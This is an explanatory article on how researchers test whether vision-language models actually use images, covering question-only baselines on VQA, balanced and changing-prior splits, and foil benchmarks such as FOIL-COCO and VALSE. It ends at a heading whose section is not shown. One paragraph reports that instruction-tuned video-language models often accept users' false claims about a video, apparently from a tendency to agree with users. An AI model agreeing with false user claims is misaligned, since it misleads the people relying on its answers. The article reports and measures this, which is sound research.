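# Foil, contrastive and deletion tests of whether vision-language models use the image

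## Why high scores on image questions did not show that models looked

A vision-language model takes an image and text and returns an answer, free text, or a score for how well the two match. Researchers usually evaluate these models by asking them questions about photographs and counting the correct answers, but that count can mislead. For example, a model that answers "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" will be right about nearly every photograph of a banana, whether or not it receives the photograph. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave this example in *VQA*, where a network that received only the questions still answered about half of them correctly.

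A model can therefore answer correctly whether or not it uses the picture. Researchers built foil, contrastive and deletion tests to distinguish the two cases, and much of that work grew out of a series of awkward results between 2015 and 2017.

### The models and the terms

Some vision-language models process the image and the text separately until the last step. CLIP, released in 2021, has separate encoders (networks that turn their input into a list of numbers) for images and text. If f(I) is the image's list and g(T) is the text's list, both scaled to length one, the model's output is their similarity, s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T). Training on 400 million image-text pairs raised this score for matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones.

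LXMERT, from 2019, mixes the two inputs earlier. Its encoders feed into cross-attention layers, which update the representation of each word using the regions of the image, and that of each region using the words. A small classifier on top returns the probability that the text and image match. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, compare both models and note that LXMERT's probability has a natural cut-off at 0.5, while CLIP's similarity score means little until it is compared with another. Both numbers are matching scores, which measure how well a text fits an image according to the model.

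The systems most people now use are language models that accept images. They convert the picture into vectors, process these alongside the words and write free text. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both tested in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), are examples. These models don't directly output a score for how well an image and a text match, so testers usually ask a question and check the reply.

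A model's language prior is the probability P(A | Q) that it assigns to an answer or caption A given only the text Q. If the model uses the image I, the probability P(A | Q, I) should change when the image does. If it stays practically the same whatever the image, the model in effect uses only the text. This is a form of unimodal collapse, in which a model relies on just one of its inputs. Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues later designed the caption tests in *VALSE* (2021) to guard against it. A model that answers "two" to every "How many...?" question has collapsed onto the text, though a model can also collapse onto the image. A prior is not a defect in itself, since most bananas are yellow, but it becomes a problem when a test cannot distinguish a model with a good prior from one that uses the image well.

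Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and close to zero when any answer is allowed. Beating chance doesn't show that a model uses the image, because a model can do so by a wide margin on its language prior alone. A text-only baseline, a separate model that never receives images, is a more informative comparison.

### Question-only models on the VQA dataset

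The 2015 VQA (visual question answering) dataset contains 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes. Paid workers wrote three questions for each photograph, with instructions to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and to write only questions that require the image, such as "What is the mustache made of?" Ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is how many of those ten gave the same answer, so an answer that matches at least three workers gets full marks.

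The instruction to write questions that require the image did not work as intended. People who read only the question scored 40.81%, against 83.30% for people who also saw the picture. A text-only baseline, an LSTM (a network that reads words in sequence), did better than the people without the picture, scoring 50.39%. These two text-only scores come from different portions of the test data, but the best model with images scored within half a point on both portions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to sampling. A likely explanation is that the LSTM had trained on many questions from the same pool of workers and learned their habits, while the people had only common sense to guide their guesses.

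Giving the network the image as well raised its score to 57.75%. Accuracy rose much less on yes/no questions (from 78.41% to 80.50%) and questions with a number as the answer (from 34.68% to 36.77%) than on all other questions (from 30.03% to 43.08%). For questions beginning "Is the", the image made no useful difference.

The workers had these habits because they were looking at the photograph while they wrote. People ask whether there is a clock tower in the picture when there is one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) measured how predictable this made the answers. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", replying "yes" without reading any further gave an accuracy of 87%.

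It also turned out that elaborate models had little to show for their elaboration. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, threw away word order, treated the question as a bag of words, attached standard image features and trained a single layer to choose an answer. This reached 55.72%, close to the much more complex networks of the day; the words alone gave about 48%. Because the model is linear, the score r of each candidate answer splits exactly into a word part and an image part:

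r = M_w x_w + M_v x_v

Here x_w and x_v are the word and image features, and M_w and M_v are the learned weights. For one photograph and the question "what are they doing", "playing wii" had the highest score from the words alone, 10.62, followed by "eating" with 9.97. The full model correctly chose "playing baseball", whose score of 10.67 was the sum of 8.66 from the words and 2.01 from the image. Most of that score came from the question, but the image changed the answer. Later research has had to distinguish how much the image contributes to the score from whether it changes the answer.

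Models could also score well on multiple-choice tests without the image. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) tested a model on Visual7W, a dataset in which people wrote three wrong options for each question, so chance is 25%. The model judged each option separately and picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Trained on the options alone, it scored 52.9%. Adding the question raised the score to 58.5%, above the 55.6% of an earlier published model that used the images through an attention mechanism. With the options, question and image, the model reached 67.1%. The image added about one point on counting questions (55% to 56%), four on "why" questions and fourteen on questions about what someone is doing.

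Some of that text-only skill came from knowledge of the world, and a good part came from knowledge of the dataset. When Jabri and colleagues trained the question-and-options model on VQA instead of Visual7W, its accuracy on Visual7W fell from 58.5% to 41.1%. They left open two explanations for why sophisticated systems did no better than simple ones. The leading models might be those that best exploited the biases, or all the models might be reaching the same limit because the task was too hard for them.

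Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, measured how often a model kept the same answer to a question when the image changed. They used the 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, a standard network gave the same answer on at least half the images. For two models with attention, the figures were 42% and 40%. Repetition is not always an error. Workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it, so a model that always replies "snow" is always right. Repeating an answer seems to have improved accuracy on this dataset. On questions where a model gave the same answer for between 50% and 55% of the images, the standard network's accuracy was 56%, compared with 54% overall, and the better attention model's was 73%, compared with 60% overall.

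### Giving each question a second image

When a question always has the same answer, the obvious fix is to add a picture for which the answer differs. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) did this for yes/no questions about clipart scenes, which are easy to edit. On the original scenes, always answering "yes" scored 68.67%. A text-only baseline scored 78.90%, and a model that also received a description of the whole scene scored 78.49%, so the image did not improve accuracy. Workers then edited the scenes as little as possible to flip the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", they only had to drag the sun into open sky. They could not flip the answer for about 6% of the test scenes, usually because the clipart library lacked something, such as rain.

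The edited scenes let Zhang and colleagues score models more strictly, giving credit only when a model answered correctly for both scenes of a pair. A text-only baseline scores zero because it must give both scenes the same answer. The whole-scene model, which had earlier scored 78.49%, got only 3.20% of the pairs right. Tossing a coin for each scene would get 25%, so the model was nearly always giving both scenes the same answer. Training on the balanced scenes raised its score to 23.13%, and a version that attended to the objects named in the question reached 34.73%.

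Photographs can't be edited this way, so Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by searching for a second photograph to go with each question. They showed a worker the 24 images most similar to the original, measured by an image-recognition network's features, and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more workers then answered the question for the new image. The answers have to be balanced for each question, in P(A | Q), because if they were only equally frequent across the whole dataset, a model could still predict the answer from the question's opening words.

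The balancing was only partly successful. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24 candidates, in one case because they needed a banana that was not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the majority answer for the new image was the same as for the old one. Still, every model trained on the original data lost accuracy on the balanced data. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and the text-only baseline fell from 48.21% to 41.40%.

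In that comparison, the prior became less useful and the pictures became harder, since each was now paired with a very similar picture that had a different answer. The text-only baseline helps separate these two causes of lower scores. It receives no pictures, so its loss of almost seven points came entirely from the less useful prior. MCB lost about six points, which fits the view that it had relied on the same prior, though some of its loss may have come from the harder pictures.

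Even on balanced data, a model that ignores the picture can get one image of each pair right, so accuracy counted over single images can still overstate how much a model looks. The text-only baseline scored 43.01% after retraining on the balanced data. Scoring by pair is more informative. One attention model, trained on the original data, answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. Retraining on balanced data raised the first figure to 17.7% and lowered the second to 49.4%, a small improvement.

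### Changing the answers between training and test

VQA v2 weakened the prior, but its training and test data still shared the same answer patterns, so learning those patterns still raised scores. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage by changing how the existing questions were split between training and test sets. They grouped questions by their opening words and correct answer, then put each whole group in one set or the other. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white", but not if the dog is black and the plate is white. In the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), white may be a common colour in training and black the most common in the test. The new split keeps the same kind of photograph, and 99% of the content words in the second version's test questions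 also occur in training.

The scores fell steeply for every model that Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested on both arrangements of the data.

| Model | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Text-only baseline | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| The same network with image features | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02 | 24.96 |
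| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

A model can use the image and still lose points on VQA-CP, because the test makes the prior misleading rather than just removing it. For example, a model that combines a blurred view of a fruit with the sound expectation that bananas are yellow is using the image, but it loses points here. The size of each fall is therefore a poor measure of how much a model ignored the image. Its lead over the text-only baseline is more informative. MCB's lead grew from about 17 points to about 20, so the image was contributing at least as much as before. The simple network's lead shrank from 8.6 points to 3.8, apparently because its image features had helped mostly when the prior already favored the right answer.

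### A forced choice between two captions

Captioning had a similar problem. By 2016 the best captioning systems outscored humans on some automatic measures, but this reflected flaws in the measures more than the quality of the systems. In *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks*, Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016) gave models the narrower task of choosing between a photograph's true caption and one distractor, where chance accuracy is 50%.

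Hodosh and Hockenmaier's most instructive task swaps two people in a caption. The true caption might have a man holding and kissing a crying little boy, and the altered one has the boy holding and kissing the man. Both captions contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must score 50%, as one model did. Hodosh and Hockenmaier discarded swaps that left the meaning unchanged ("a man talking with a woman") and swaps that made the caption ungrammatical, which left 296 pairs.

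A captioning model was right 69.3% of the time when choosing the caption that correctly said who was doing what to whom. Hodosh and Hockenmaier also tested a bigram model, which receives no image and uses only how often one word follows another in captions, and it scored 69.8%. Men carry children more often than children carry men, and regularities like this were enough to account for the captioning model's whole score. Models trained to rank captions by their fit to an image, which depend less on fluent wording, scored 52%.

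When the wrong caption was instead one that a person had written for another photograph of a similar scene, the bigram model dropped to 47.9% and the ranking models rose to between 88% and 90%. So the ranking models did use the image, at least well enough to tell similar scenes apart, but they could not connect it with word order. The results also depend heavily on where the wrong caption comes from, because the wording of an artificial sentence can reveal that it is wrong, while a real caption for another picture has no such flaw.

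### Altering the text, changing the image, removing the image

Swapping the people in a caption is an early foil test. A foil is a caption changed in one word or phrase so that it is false of the image, and the test checks whether the model prefers the true caption for the same image. *FOIL it!* (Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2017) soon extended the idea to hundreds of thousands of captions. Foils are easy to make because they don't require new photographs. But the model compares two different texts, and one may be more likely than the other even without the image, as the bigram model's 69.8% shows.

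A contrastive test can keep the words fixed and change the image, as *Yin and Yang* and VQA v2 do. The two items form a contrastive pair, which means they differ minimally and have different right answers. Since the question is identical in both, a model that relies only on the language prior will give the same answer twice and cannot get both right. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a model may examine both pictures and still miss the small detail that separates them.

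A deletion test removes the image or replaces it with a blank, degraded or unrelated one, then has the same vision-language model answer again. The model's score is its image-absent accuracy. A text-only baseline, by contrast, is a separately trained model that shows how well a system built to guess can do from the wording alone. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh ran a version of the deletion test in 2016, replacing the image features with their average over many images, and found that the answers depended far more on the question than on the picture. Asadi and colleagues report that four newer large models kept on average 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy with no image.

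## Making a caption false by changing one phrase

Swapping two people in a caption, as Hodosh and Hockenmaier did, can leave it true or make it ungrammatical. A large foil test needs a procedure that avoids such cases or filters them out. FOIL-COCO, which Shekhar and colleagues built in 2017, replaces nouns by a fixed rule. VALSE, which Parcalabescu and colleagues built in 2021, uses a separate method for each of six linguistic phenomena, and people checked every item.

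### How FOIL-COCO replaces a noun

Each COCO photograph comes with at least five human-written captions and a list of the objects in it. COCO sorts the objects into 91 categories, such as "dog" and "bicycle", and groups these into 11 supercategories, such as "animal" and "vehicle". Shekhar and colleagues combined the captions and object lists in four steps.

1. They paired category names within each supercategory, so that "bicycle" could become "motorcycle" and "bird" could become "dog". They left out names of more than one word, such as "traffic light". This gave 472 pairs of an original word and its replacement.
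2. They divided these pairs at random, using 256 to make training captions and 216 to make test captions, so that a model could not succeed by memorising which word replaces which.
3. They replaced a noun only if it occurred in more than one of the photograph's captions, a sign that the object is easy to see. The replacement had to be an object that COCO did not list for that photograph. This produced about 2.2 million candidate foils for training and 1.1 million for testing.
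4. They kept the candidates that a captioning system called Neuraltalk found most likely. For an image I and a candidate caption C, they estimated the likelihood as 1 − l(C, N(I)), where N(I) is the caption that Neuraltalk generates for the image and l is the error between the two captions. This left 197,788 foils for training and 99,480 for testing, each with its original caption.

The last step favours foils that fit both the scene and the usual phrasing of captions. For example, one photograph shows cyclists approaching a bird, and the foil describes them as approaching a dog.

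A model can still learn that certain words appear more often in foils than in true captions, even when the word pairs are divided between the training and test sets. Nearly all the same words occur in both sets of foils, and a model that judges one caption at a time is never given the two words of a pair together.

### Classifying, locating and correcting the error

Shekhar and colleagues set three tasks: classify a caption as true or foiled, locate the wrong word in a foil, and correct that word. They tested two question-answering models, one captioning model, a text-only baseline, and a simple network that joined text and image features. For comparison, 738 English speakers judged 984 image-caption pairs, with three judgements per pair. These are the results for classification, where guessing gives 50%.

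| | All captions (%) | True captions (%) | Foils (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 55.62 | 86.20 | 25.04 |
| Simple text-and-image network | 61.07 | 89.16 | 32.98 |
| Captioning model | 42.21 | 38.98 | 45.44 |
| Question-answering model without attention | 63.26 | 92.02 | 34.51 |
| Question-answering model with attention | 64.14 | 91.89 | 36.38 |
| People, majority of three | 92.89 | 91.24 | 94.52 |
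| People, all three correct | 76.32 | 73.73 | 78.90 |

The best model separated true captions from foils better than the text-only baseline did, but it still called most foils true. It called 92% of the true captions and 64% of the foils true, compared with 86% and 75% for the baseline.

The captioning model did worse than guessing, probably in large part because of how it was adapted to the task. Shekhar and colleagues removed each word of a caption in turn and had the model fill the gap. They classified the caption as a foil if any refilled version was more probable than the original. People often choose a word that is not the most probable one, so this rule rejected 61% of the true captions. It rejected only 45% of the foils, perhaps because the fourth construction step had selected foils to which another captioning system gave a high probability.

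To find which word led a question-answering model to reject a caption, Shekhar and colleagues hid parts of the caption and measured how much the model's output changed. The model with attention located the wrong noun in 38.79% of foils, compared with 23.25% by chance. People who had recognised a foil located the wrong word 97% of the time. When the task was to correct the wrong word, the captioning model scored 22.16% and the two question-answering models scored below 5%, compared with 1.38% by chance. Only the captioning model had been trained to predict missing words, so the other two may have recognised the object in the picture and still failed.

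Accuracy also varied widely between word pairs. The question-answering model without attention caught every foil in which "glove" replaced "racket", but only 0.35% of those in which "airplane" replaced "bus". A model that checked the photograph should have noticed more often that there was no airplane, whereas a caption about a tennis player swinging a glove sounds wrong even without the photograph. Both question-answering models also made more mistakes when the original word and the foil were close in meaning, and when either word was common in the captions.

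Shekhar and colleagues concluded that the models failed to integrate language and vision. They thought the models' representations were too coarse to detect a mismatch, locate it in the caption, or identify the right object in the image. They also took the text-only baseline's score of 55.62% as evidence that the wording offered few clues to which captions were false. However, Parcalabescu and colleagues later found that text-only language models could pick out most of the foils in a sample.

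### What makes a foil valid

Parcalabescu and colleagues call an item valid if its foil changes as little of the caption as possible and is false of the image, and if people who had no part in writing it accept the caption and reject the foil.

FOIL-COCO's rule usually produces foils that meet these conditions, but not always. One caption described blue and orange birds in a tree. Because "orange" is also a COCO category, the fruit, the rule changed the caption to "Blue and banana large birds on tree with metal pot". All three human judges accepted it, presumably because they read "banana" as a colour. Another photograph shows a cat lying on a bed beside an open laptop, and the foil puts the cat beside "an opened keyboard". The judges accepted this too, and the foil is close to true because a laptop has a keyboard.

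The original captions can also contain errors. One COCO worker called a bicycle a motorcycle, and another described a "drown and white dog". Shekhar and colleagues suggest that such errors are why people did slightly worse on true captions than on foils.

A foil can also be false but odd. "A man stands under a chair" is a poor foil for "a man stands on a chair", because most readers would reject it without seeing the picture. Parcalabescu and colleagues use the term plausibility bias for foils that are less likely or less natural than the captions. They distinguish it from distributional bias, in which some words are more frequent in foils than in true captions, so a model can use those words to identify foils even if each foil reads naturally. An item can meet all three conditions for validity and still have either bias.

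### Six recipes in VALSE

VALSE takes its captions from existing datasets, sometimes by turning a question and its answer into a statement. The last column of the table gives the number of candidate items that passed the human check.

| Phenomenon | Example (caption / foil) | How the foil is made | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are no animals shown / There are animals shown | Add or remove "no" | 505 of 534 |
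| Plurality | A small copper vase with some flowers / exactly one flower in it | Switch singular and plural | 851 of 1,000 |
| Counting | There are four / six zebras | Change the number | 2,459 of 2,756 |
| Spatial relations | A cat plays with a pocket knife on / underneath a table | Replace the preposition | 535 of 614 |
| Actions | A man shouts at a woman / A woman shouts at a man | Swap the participants or replace the verb | 1,597 of 1,821 |
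| Coreference | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No / Yes | Reverse the answer | 812 of 1,057 |

The counting items come in three versions. In the adversarial version, every true caption contains a number of four or more and every foil a number from zero to three. Small numbers are the most common in ordinary captions, so a model that favours familiar numbers will choose the foil. Another version uses only small numbers, which shows how well a model counts when every number is familiar. The adversarial version works only if models have not trained on it, since a model that had learned the pattern could pick the larger number without using the image.

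Plurality foils needed an extra step because changing a plural to a singular can leave a caption true. If a vase has some flowers in it, it also has a flower in it. Writing "exactly one flower" makes the foil false, but if those words appeared only in foils, a model could identify the foils from the wording alone. Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore inserted a phrase such as "exactly one", "a single", "some" or "a number of" into every caption and foil, and changed some captions from singular to plural and others from plural to singular.

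For coreference, replacing one pronoun with another tends to produce nonsense, as in "A woman is driving a motorcycle. Is he wearing a helmet?" Reversing the yes/no answer to the question instead leaves the pronoun in place, but the test then depends on how a model handles "yes" and "no". This matters for models like CLIP, which were trained mostly on captions. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) reports that a CLIP-based score does poorly on text that combines a question with a yes/no answer, so a low result here may have little to do with pronouns.

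#### Language models that propose replacements

For prepositions and verbs, Parcalabescu and colleagues used language models to generate natural-sounding replacements. They hid the preposition in a caption and used SpanBERT, a model that fills gaps of several words, to generate a replacement of one to three words. They kept a replacement only if it also occurred as a preposition elsewhere in the captions. They then scored each foil's grammar with a separate model and discarded those below 0.8. To keep word frequencies similar, they looked for a reverse swap to match each replacement, so that if "on" became "underneath" in one caption, "underneath" became "on" in another.

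They took replacement verbs from the suggestions of BERT, a related model, and kept only those among the 504 verbs in the source dataset. They excluded synonyms of the original verb, as well as more general and more specific verbs, because these could leave the caption true. Swapping the participants needs no suggestions and keeps the same words, but it can produce absurd captions such as "A ball throws a tennis player".

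#### Filtering out foils that remain true

Parcalabescu and colleagues then used a natural language inference model, which takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If a true caption entails the foil, the foil is also true of the image and must be discarded. For example, the caption "A mother scolds her son" entails "A mother talks to her son", so that foil is discarded. "A mother encourages her son" contradicts the caption and is a good foil. "A mother camps with her son" neither follows from the caption nor contradicts it, so someone has to check the image to see whether it is false.

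The filter worked well for some phenomena and badly for others. In a hand-checked sample of 30 preposition items, the model made two errors. For plurality, all its "contradiction" labels in the sample were right, but a third of its "entailment" labels were wrong. For both phenomena, Parcalabescu and colleagues kept only the foils labelled as contradictions. For actions, up to 97.1% of the entailment labels were wrong. The filter would have discarded many good foils, so the researchers relied on human judges for actions instead.

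#### The human check

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged each item. They saw the image with the caption and foil in random order and the differing words in bold, but were not told which text was which. They could answer that only one of the texts was accurate, that both were, that neither was, or that they could not tell. An item stayed in VALSE if at least two of the three workers answered that only the caption was accurate.

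Overall, 87.7% of the items passed. That figure includes 1,000 items sampled from FOIL-COCO, of which 943 passed; without them, it is 86.9%. The workers were unanimous on 73.6% of the items that passed, and one worker dissented on each of the rest.

Because discarding items can upset the balance of words, Parcalabescu and colleagues compared the word frequencies in foils (f) and captions (c) before and after the check, using the Jensen–Shannon measure:

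JS(f ‖ c) = √([KL(f ‖ m) + KL(c ‖ m)] / 2)

Here m is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one distribution differs from another. The resulting measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. The check changed this measure very little. For prepositions, it rose from 0.083 to 0.114. But the balance was already uneven before the check, and among the items that passed, the measure was 0.629 for existence and 0.766 for plurality. For adversarial counting, it is 1 by design.

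### Choosing what to change, and how

A replacement rule is easy to apply and predictable, but it cannot distinguish a word used for a fruit from the same word used for a colour. A language model uses the rest of the sentence, so it produces more natural foils. However, a word that fits the sentence well is also more likely to fit the picture, so the more a builder relies on language models, the more they need to check for foils that are still true.

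Nouns are easier to replace than verbs or prepositions because COCO's labels show whether a dog is in the photograph, but no comparable list covers what is "on" or "underneath" something else. When VALSE checked all three kinds of foil with the same voting rule, workers accepted 94.3% of the noun foils from FOIL-COCO, 87.1% of the preposition foils and 83.2% of the verb foils. They were unanimous on 81.1% of the noun candidates, but on only a little over half of the others. Noun foils are therefore the cleanest, but they mostly test whether a model can recognise objects, while preposition and verb foils test whether it understands how the objects are connected.

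Dataset builders also have to decide how many errors to put in a caption, since each extra error gives a model another chance to detect that the caption is wrong. Shekhar and colleagues insisted on one, and criticised an earlier dataset in which a wrong caption changed two elephants in a grass field to a herd of giraffes in a dirt field.

*FineMatch* (Hua, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses captions with zero to three errors and requires the model to find all of them, so extra errors do not make the task easier. The model is not told how many there are, and must list each wrong phrase, classify it as an entity, relation, attribute or number error, and supply a correction. For some of these captions, GPT-4 broke a true caption into its parts, replaced some of them with false ones of the same part of speech, and reassembled the sentence. Automatic filters removed captions that were ungrammatical,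 contrary to common sense or wildly unlike the image, and human annotators revised the rest. The revised foils still scored somewhat lower for plausibility than the original captions.

Hua and colleagues also collected mismatches that nobody had written on purpose, by running text searches over large image collections and having annotators mark where the retrieved image differed from the search text. The search text is an ordinary caption, so it has no traces of editing, but the dataset's builders can't control what the error will be.

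### Foils and contrast sets

Foils resemble contrast sets, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed mainly for tests of language. To make a contrast set, the creators of a dataset edit items from its test set by hand, in small ways that usually change the right answer. For example, they might turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one by changing a few words. A model that has learned the task should change its answer too.

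The edited review is a new item with its own right answer, whereas a foil is by definition false of its image. A contrast set tests the task its dataset was built for, such as judging whether a review is favourable. Parcalabescu and colleagues instead start from a linguistic phenomenon, such as plurality, and draw examples from whichever datasets contain it. VQA v2's pairs of similar photographs are closer to contrast sets than to foils, because the same question has a different right answer for each photograph.

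### Video and other languages

Test builders can make a video caption false by changing the order of events. *ViLMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023) alters how many times an action happens, who does what to whom, and how an object changes. In one caption, a sheet of paper is unfolded at first, someone folds it, and it ends up folded. The foil reverses the whole sequence, so both texts describe a coherent event.

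For rare actions, Kesen and colleagues made the foil more plausible than the true caption. The true caption describes something unusual, such as cutting a keyboard, and the foil describes something ordinary, such as typing on one. GPT-2, a language model that received only the text, chose the true caption 25.9% of the time, so a model with a strong language prior has to overcome that prior to succeed.

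They also added an easier "proficiency test" to each main test. For example, a model might first have to reject a foil that names the wrong object, and it would get credit for the harder item only if it passed both tests. Like scoring by pair, this guards against lucky guesses. Under the same two-out-of-three rule as VALSE, only 61.19% of the main items passed the human check.

*All-in-one* (Testa, Bonetta and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAIA, a benchmark of 100 short videos about life in Italy, with text originally written in Italian. Native speakers gave eight answers to each of 2,400 questions. GPT-4o combined each question and answer into a true statement, which was then paired with a false one that changed only the element being tested. Semi-automatic checks tested whether the change was minimal and whether the two statements contradicted each other. The eight pairs for each question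 test the same fact in several wordings. The best model chose the true statement in 84% of pairs, but it chose correctly in all eight pairs and also answered the question correctly in its own words for only 31% of the questions.

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), one of two projects that year to change what foils are for, uses them for training as well as testing. A language model that never receives the image splits a caption into entities, such as "a brown horse", and relations, such as "person riding horse", then changes exactly one component of each. Because the changed text might accurately describe something else in the photograph, the test items are also checked against the image and reviewed manually. Since the same pipeline produces the training and test foils, a model may learn patterns in their wording during training and use them to score better on the test.

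*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) presents each foil as a user's false claim about a video and tests whether the model rejects it. The claims reorder events, substitute a similar action, reverse a change of state or alter an object's attributes. One model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, rejected about a quarter of them. A model may accept a false claim because it tends to agree with users, even if it has processed the video correctly. Base models were consistently better at rejecting false claims than instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which suggests that this tendency accounts for part of the failure.

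Translating a foil test can introduce unintended differences between the true caption and the foil. Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) extended an English dataset to 13 more languages in *MultiInpaintCOCO*. In the original, each foil changes one keyword and comes with a version of the photograph edited to match. Before translating, they reviewed all 1,260 items and kept 953, discarding those with visible editing marks or changes too subtle to need a new caption. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of the captions. In one Azerbaijani pair, the elephant becomes a giraffe as intended, but the verb for "feeds" also changes, so the captions differ in more than one word.

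Manea and colleagues also paired a false English caption with a true one in another language. Most models were biased towards the English caption, Gemma 3 most strongly and Qwen 3 least, although these two models had similar accuracy when both captions were in the same language.

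## Checking whether the foils can be spotted without the image

A foil can pass a human check like VALSE's and still be identifiable from its wording alone. Researchers usually test for this by running a text-only baseline on the finished items. If the wording contains no clues, the baseline should be right about half the time. But a score near 50% can also mean that the baseline was too weak to find the clues, as happened with FOIL-COCO.

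### Telltale words in FOIL-COCO

The text-only baseline that Shekhar and colleagues (2017) trained on FOIL-COCO classified 55.62% of the captions correctly. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a simpler text-only baseline, a small neural network that received each caption as a bag of words and classified it as true or foiled. It classified 89.33% of the captions correctly and caught 90.34% of the foils, while the earlier baseline caught 25.04% of them.

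They also tested what the image added.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard image features only | 50.01 |
| Words only | 89.33 |
| Words and standard image features | 88.42 |
| Words and object counts from a detector | 95.14 |
| Words and object counts from COCO's labels | 96.45 |

Standard image features did not help at all, but object counts did. The counts helped partly because they came from the same COCO labels that Shekhar and colleagues had used to choose replacement objects that were not in the photograph. A model can therefore do better on this test by using the image, but it can also reach 89% without it.

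Madhyastha and colleagues used LIME, a method that hides different words of a caption and estimates how much each one affects the classifier's output. The foil word was the most important word in 96.56% of cases. In "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", for example, the most important word was the foil word "ball".

The likely reason is that the training and test foils share most of their words, though not their word pairs. Suppose that 900 true captions mention a dog and 100 mention a sheep, and that each foil swaps one animal for the other. The foils then mention a sheep 900 times and a dog 100 times. A classifier that calls every sheep caption false and every dog caption true will label 1,800 of the 2,000 captions correctly, or 90%. A classifier can learn this distributional bias from single words, so keeping the dog–sheep pair out of the test set does not solve the problem.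 If the test foils replace "cow" with "sheep", the word "sheep" is still a sign of a foil.

It is less clear why the first baseline did not reveal the bias. That baseline was an LSTM, but when Madhyastha and colleagues trained an LSTM on the words alone, it scored 85.07%. They did not identify the cause of the difference, which may be a detail of how the models were trained.

They found no such bias in companion datasets with altered verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions. For adverbs this is weak evidence, because only 1,011 of the 53,381 training captions were foils, which gives a classifier few examples to learn from.

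### Perplexity on VALSE

A model that has never trained on FOIL-COCO cannot have learned its telltale words. It may still notice that a foil sounds odd, which is plausibility bias. Parcalabescu and colleagues tested for this with GPT-1 and GPT-2, two language models that had not trained on any foils. For a caption of n words, a language model's perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(w_k | w_1, …, w_(k−1)))

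Perplexity is low when each word is easy to predict from the words before it. The text-only check chooses the text with the lower perplexity for each item and counts how often it is the true caption. The table compares these results with pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of items in which a vision-language model gives the true caption the higher matching score. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Items | GPT-1 (%) | GPT-2 (%) | CLIP (%) | Best of five vision-language models (%) |
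|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 61.8 | 58.0 | 66.9 | 95.6 |
| Plurality | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| Counting, balanced | 51.2 | 51.6 | 62.1 | 76.7 |
| Counting, adversarial | 69.5 | 45.3 | 57.5 | 77.3 |
| Spatial relations | 77.2 | 75.0 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Actions, verb replaced | 65.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Actions, participants swapped | 72.2 | 76.9 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Coreference, standard | 45.6 | 54.5 | 52.1 | 75.7 |
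| Sample from FOIL-COCO | 77.5 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

The language models did about as well as guessing on plurality, balanced counting and coreference, but they beat all five vision-language models on spatial relations and swapped participants. Parcalabescu and colleagues had used a language model and a grammar filter to make the spatial foils sound natural. They think language models can still spot these foils because some combinations of nouns and prepositions are rare. Foils that swap participants have a similar problem, because many verbs accept only certain subjects.

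Comparing word frequencies would not have revealed the problem with swapped participants, since the caption and the foil contain the same words. The plurality captions and foils, by contrast, differ greatly in their word frequencies, but GPT-2's perplexity barely separates them. A classifier trained on plurality items might do much better than GPT-2, because it could learn which words are typical of foils.

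The choice of language model matters too. On adversarial counting, GPT-1 scored 69.5% and GPT-2 scored 45.3%. With 691 items, chance would rarely move a score more than four points from 50%, so the gap is real. Someone who had run only GPT-2 would have missed a strong cue.

Parcalabescu and colleagues treat the text-only scores as a baseline that a vision-language model should exceed. CLIP's 88.8% on the FOIL-COCO sample is 39 points above chance but only 8 points above GPT-2. A score below the baseline is poor evidence that a model uses the image, although the model may still use it and be worse than GPT-2 at judging language.

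### Nonsense foils in ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList

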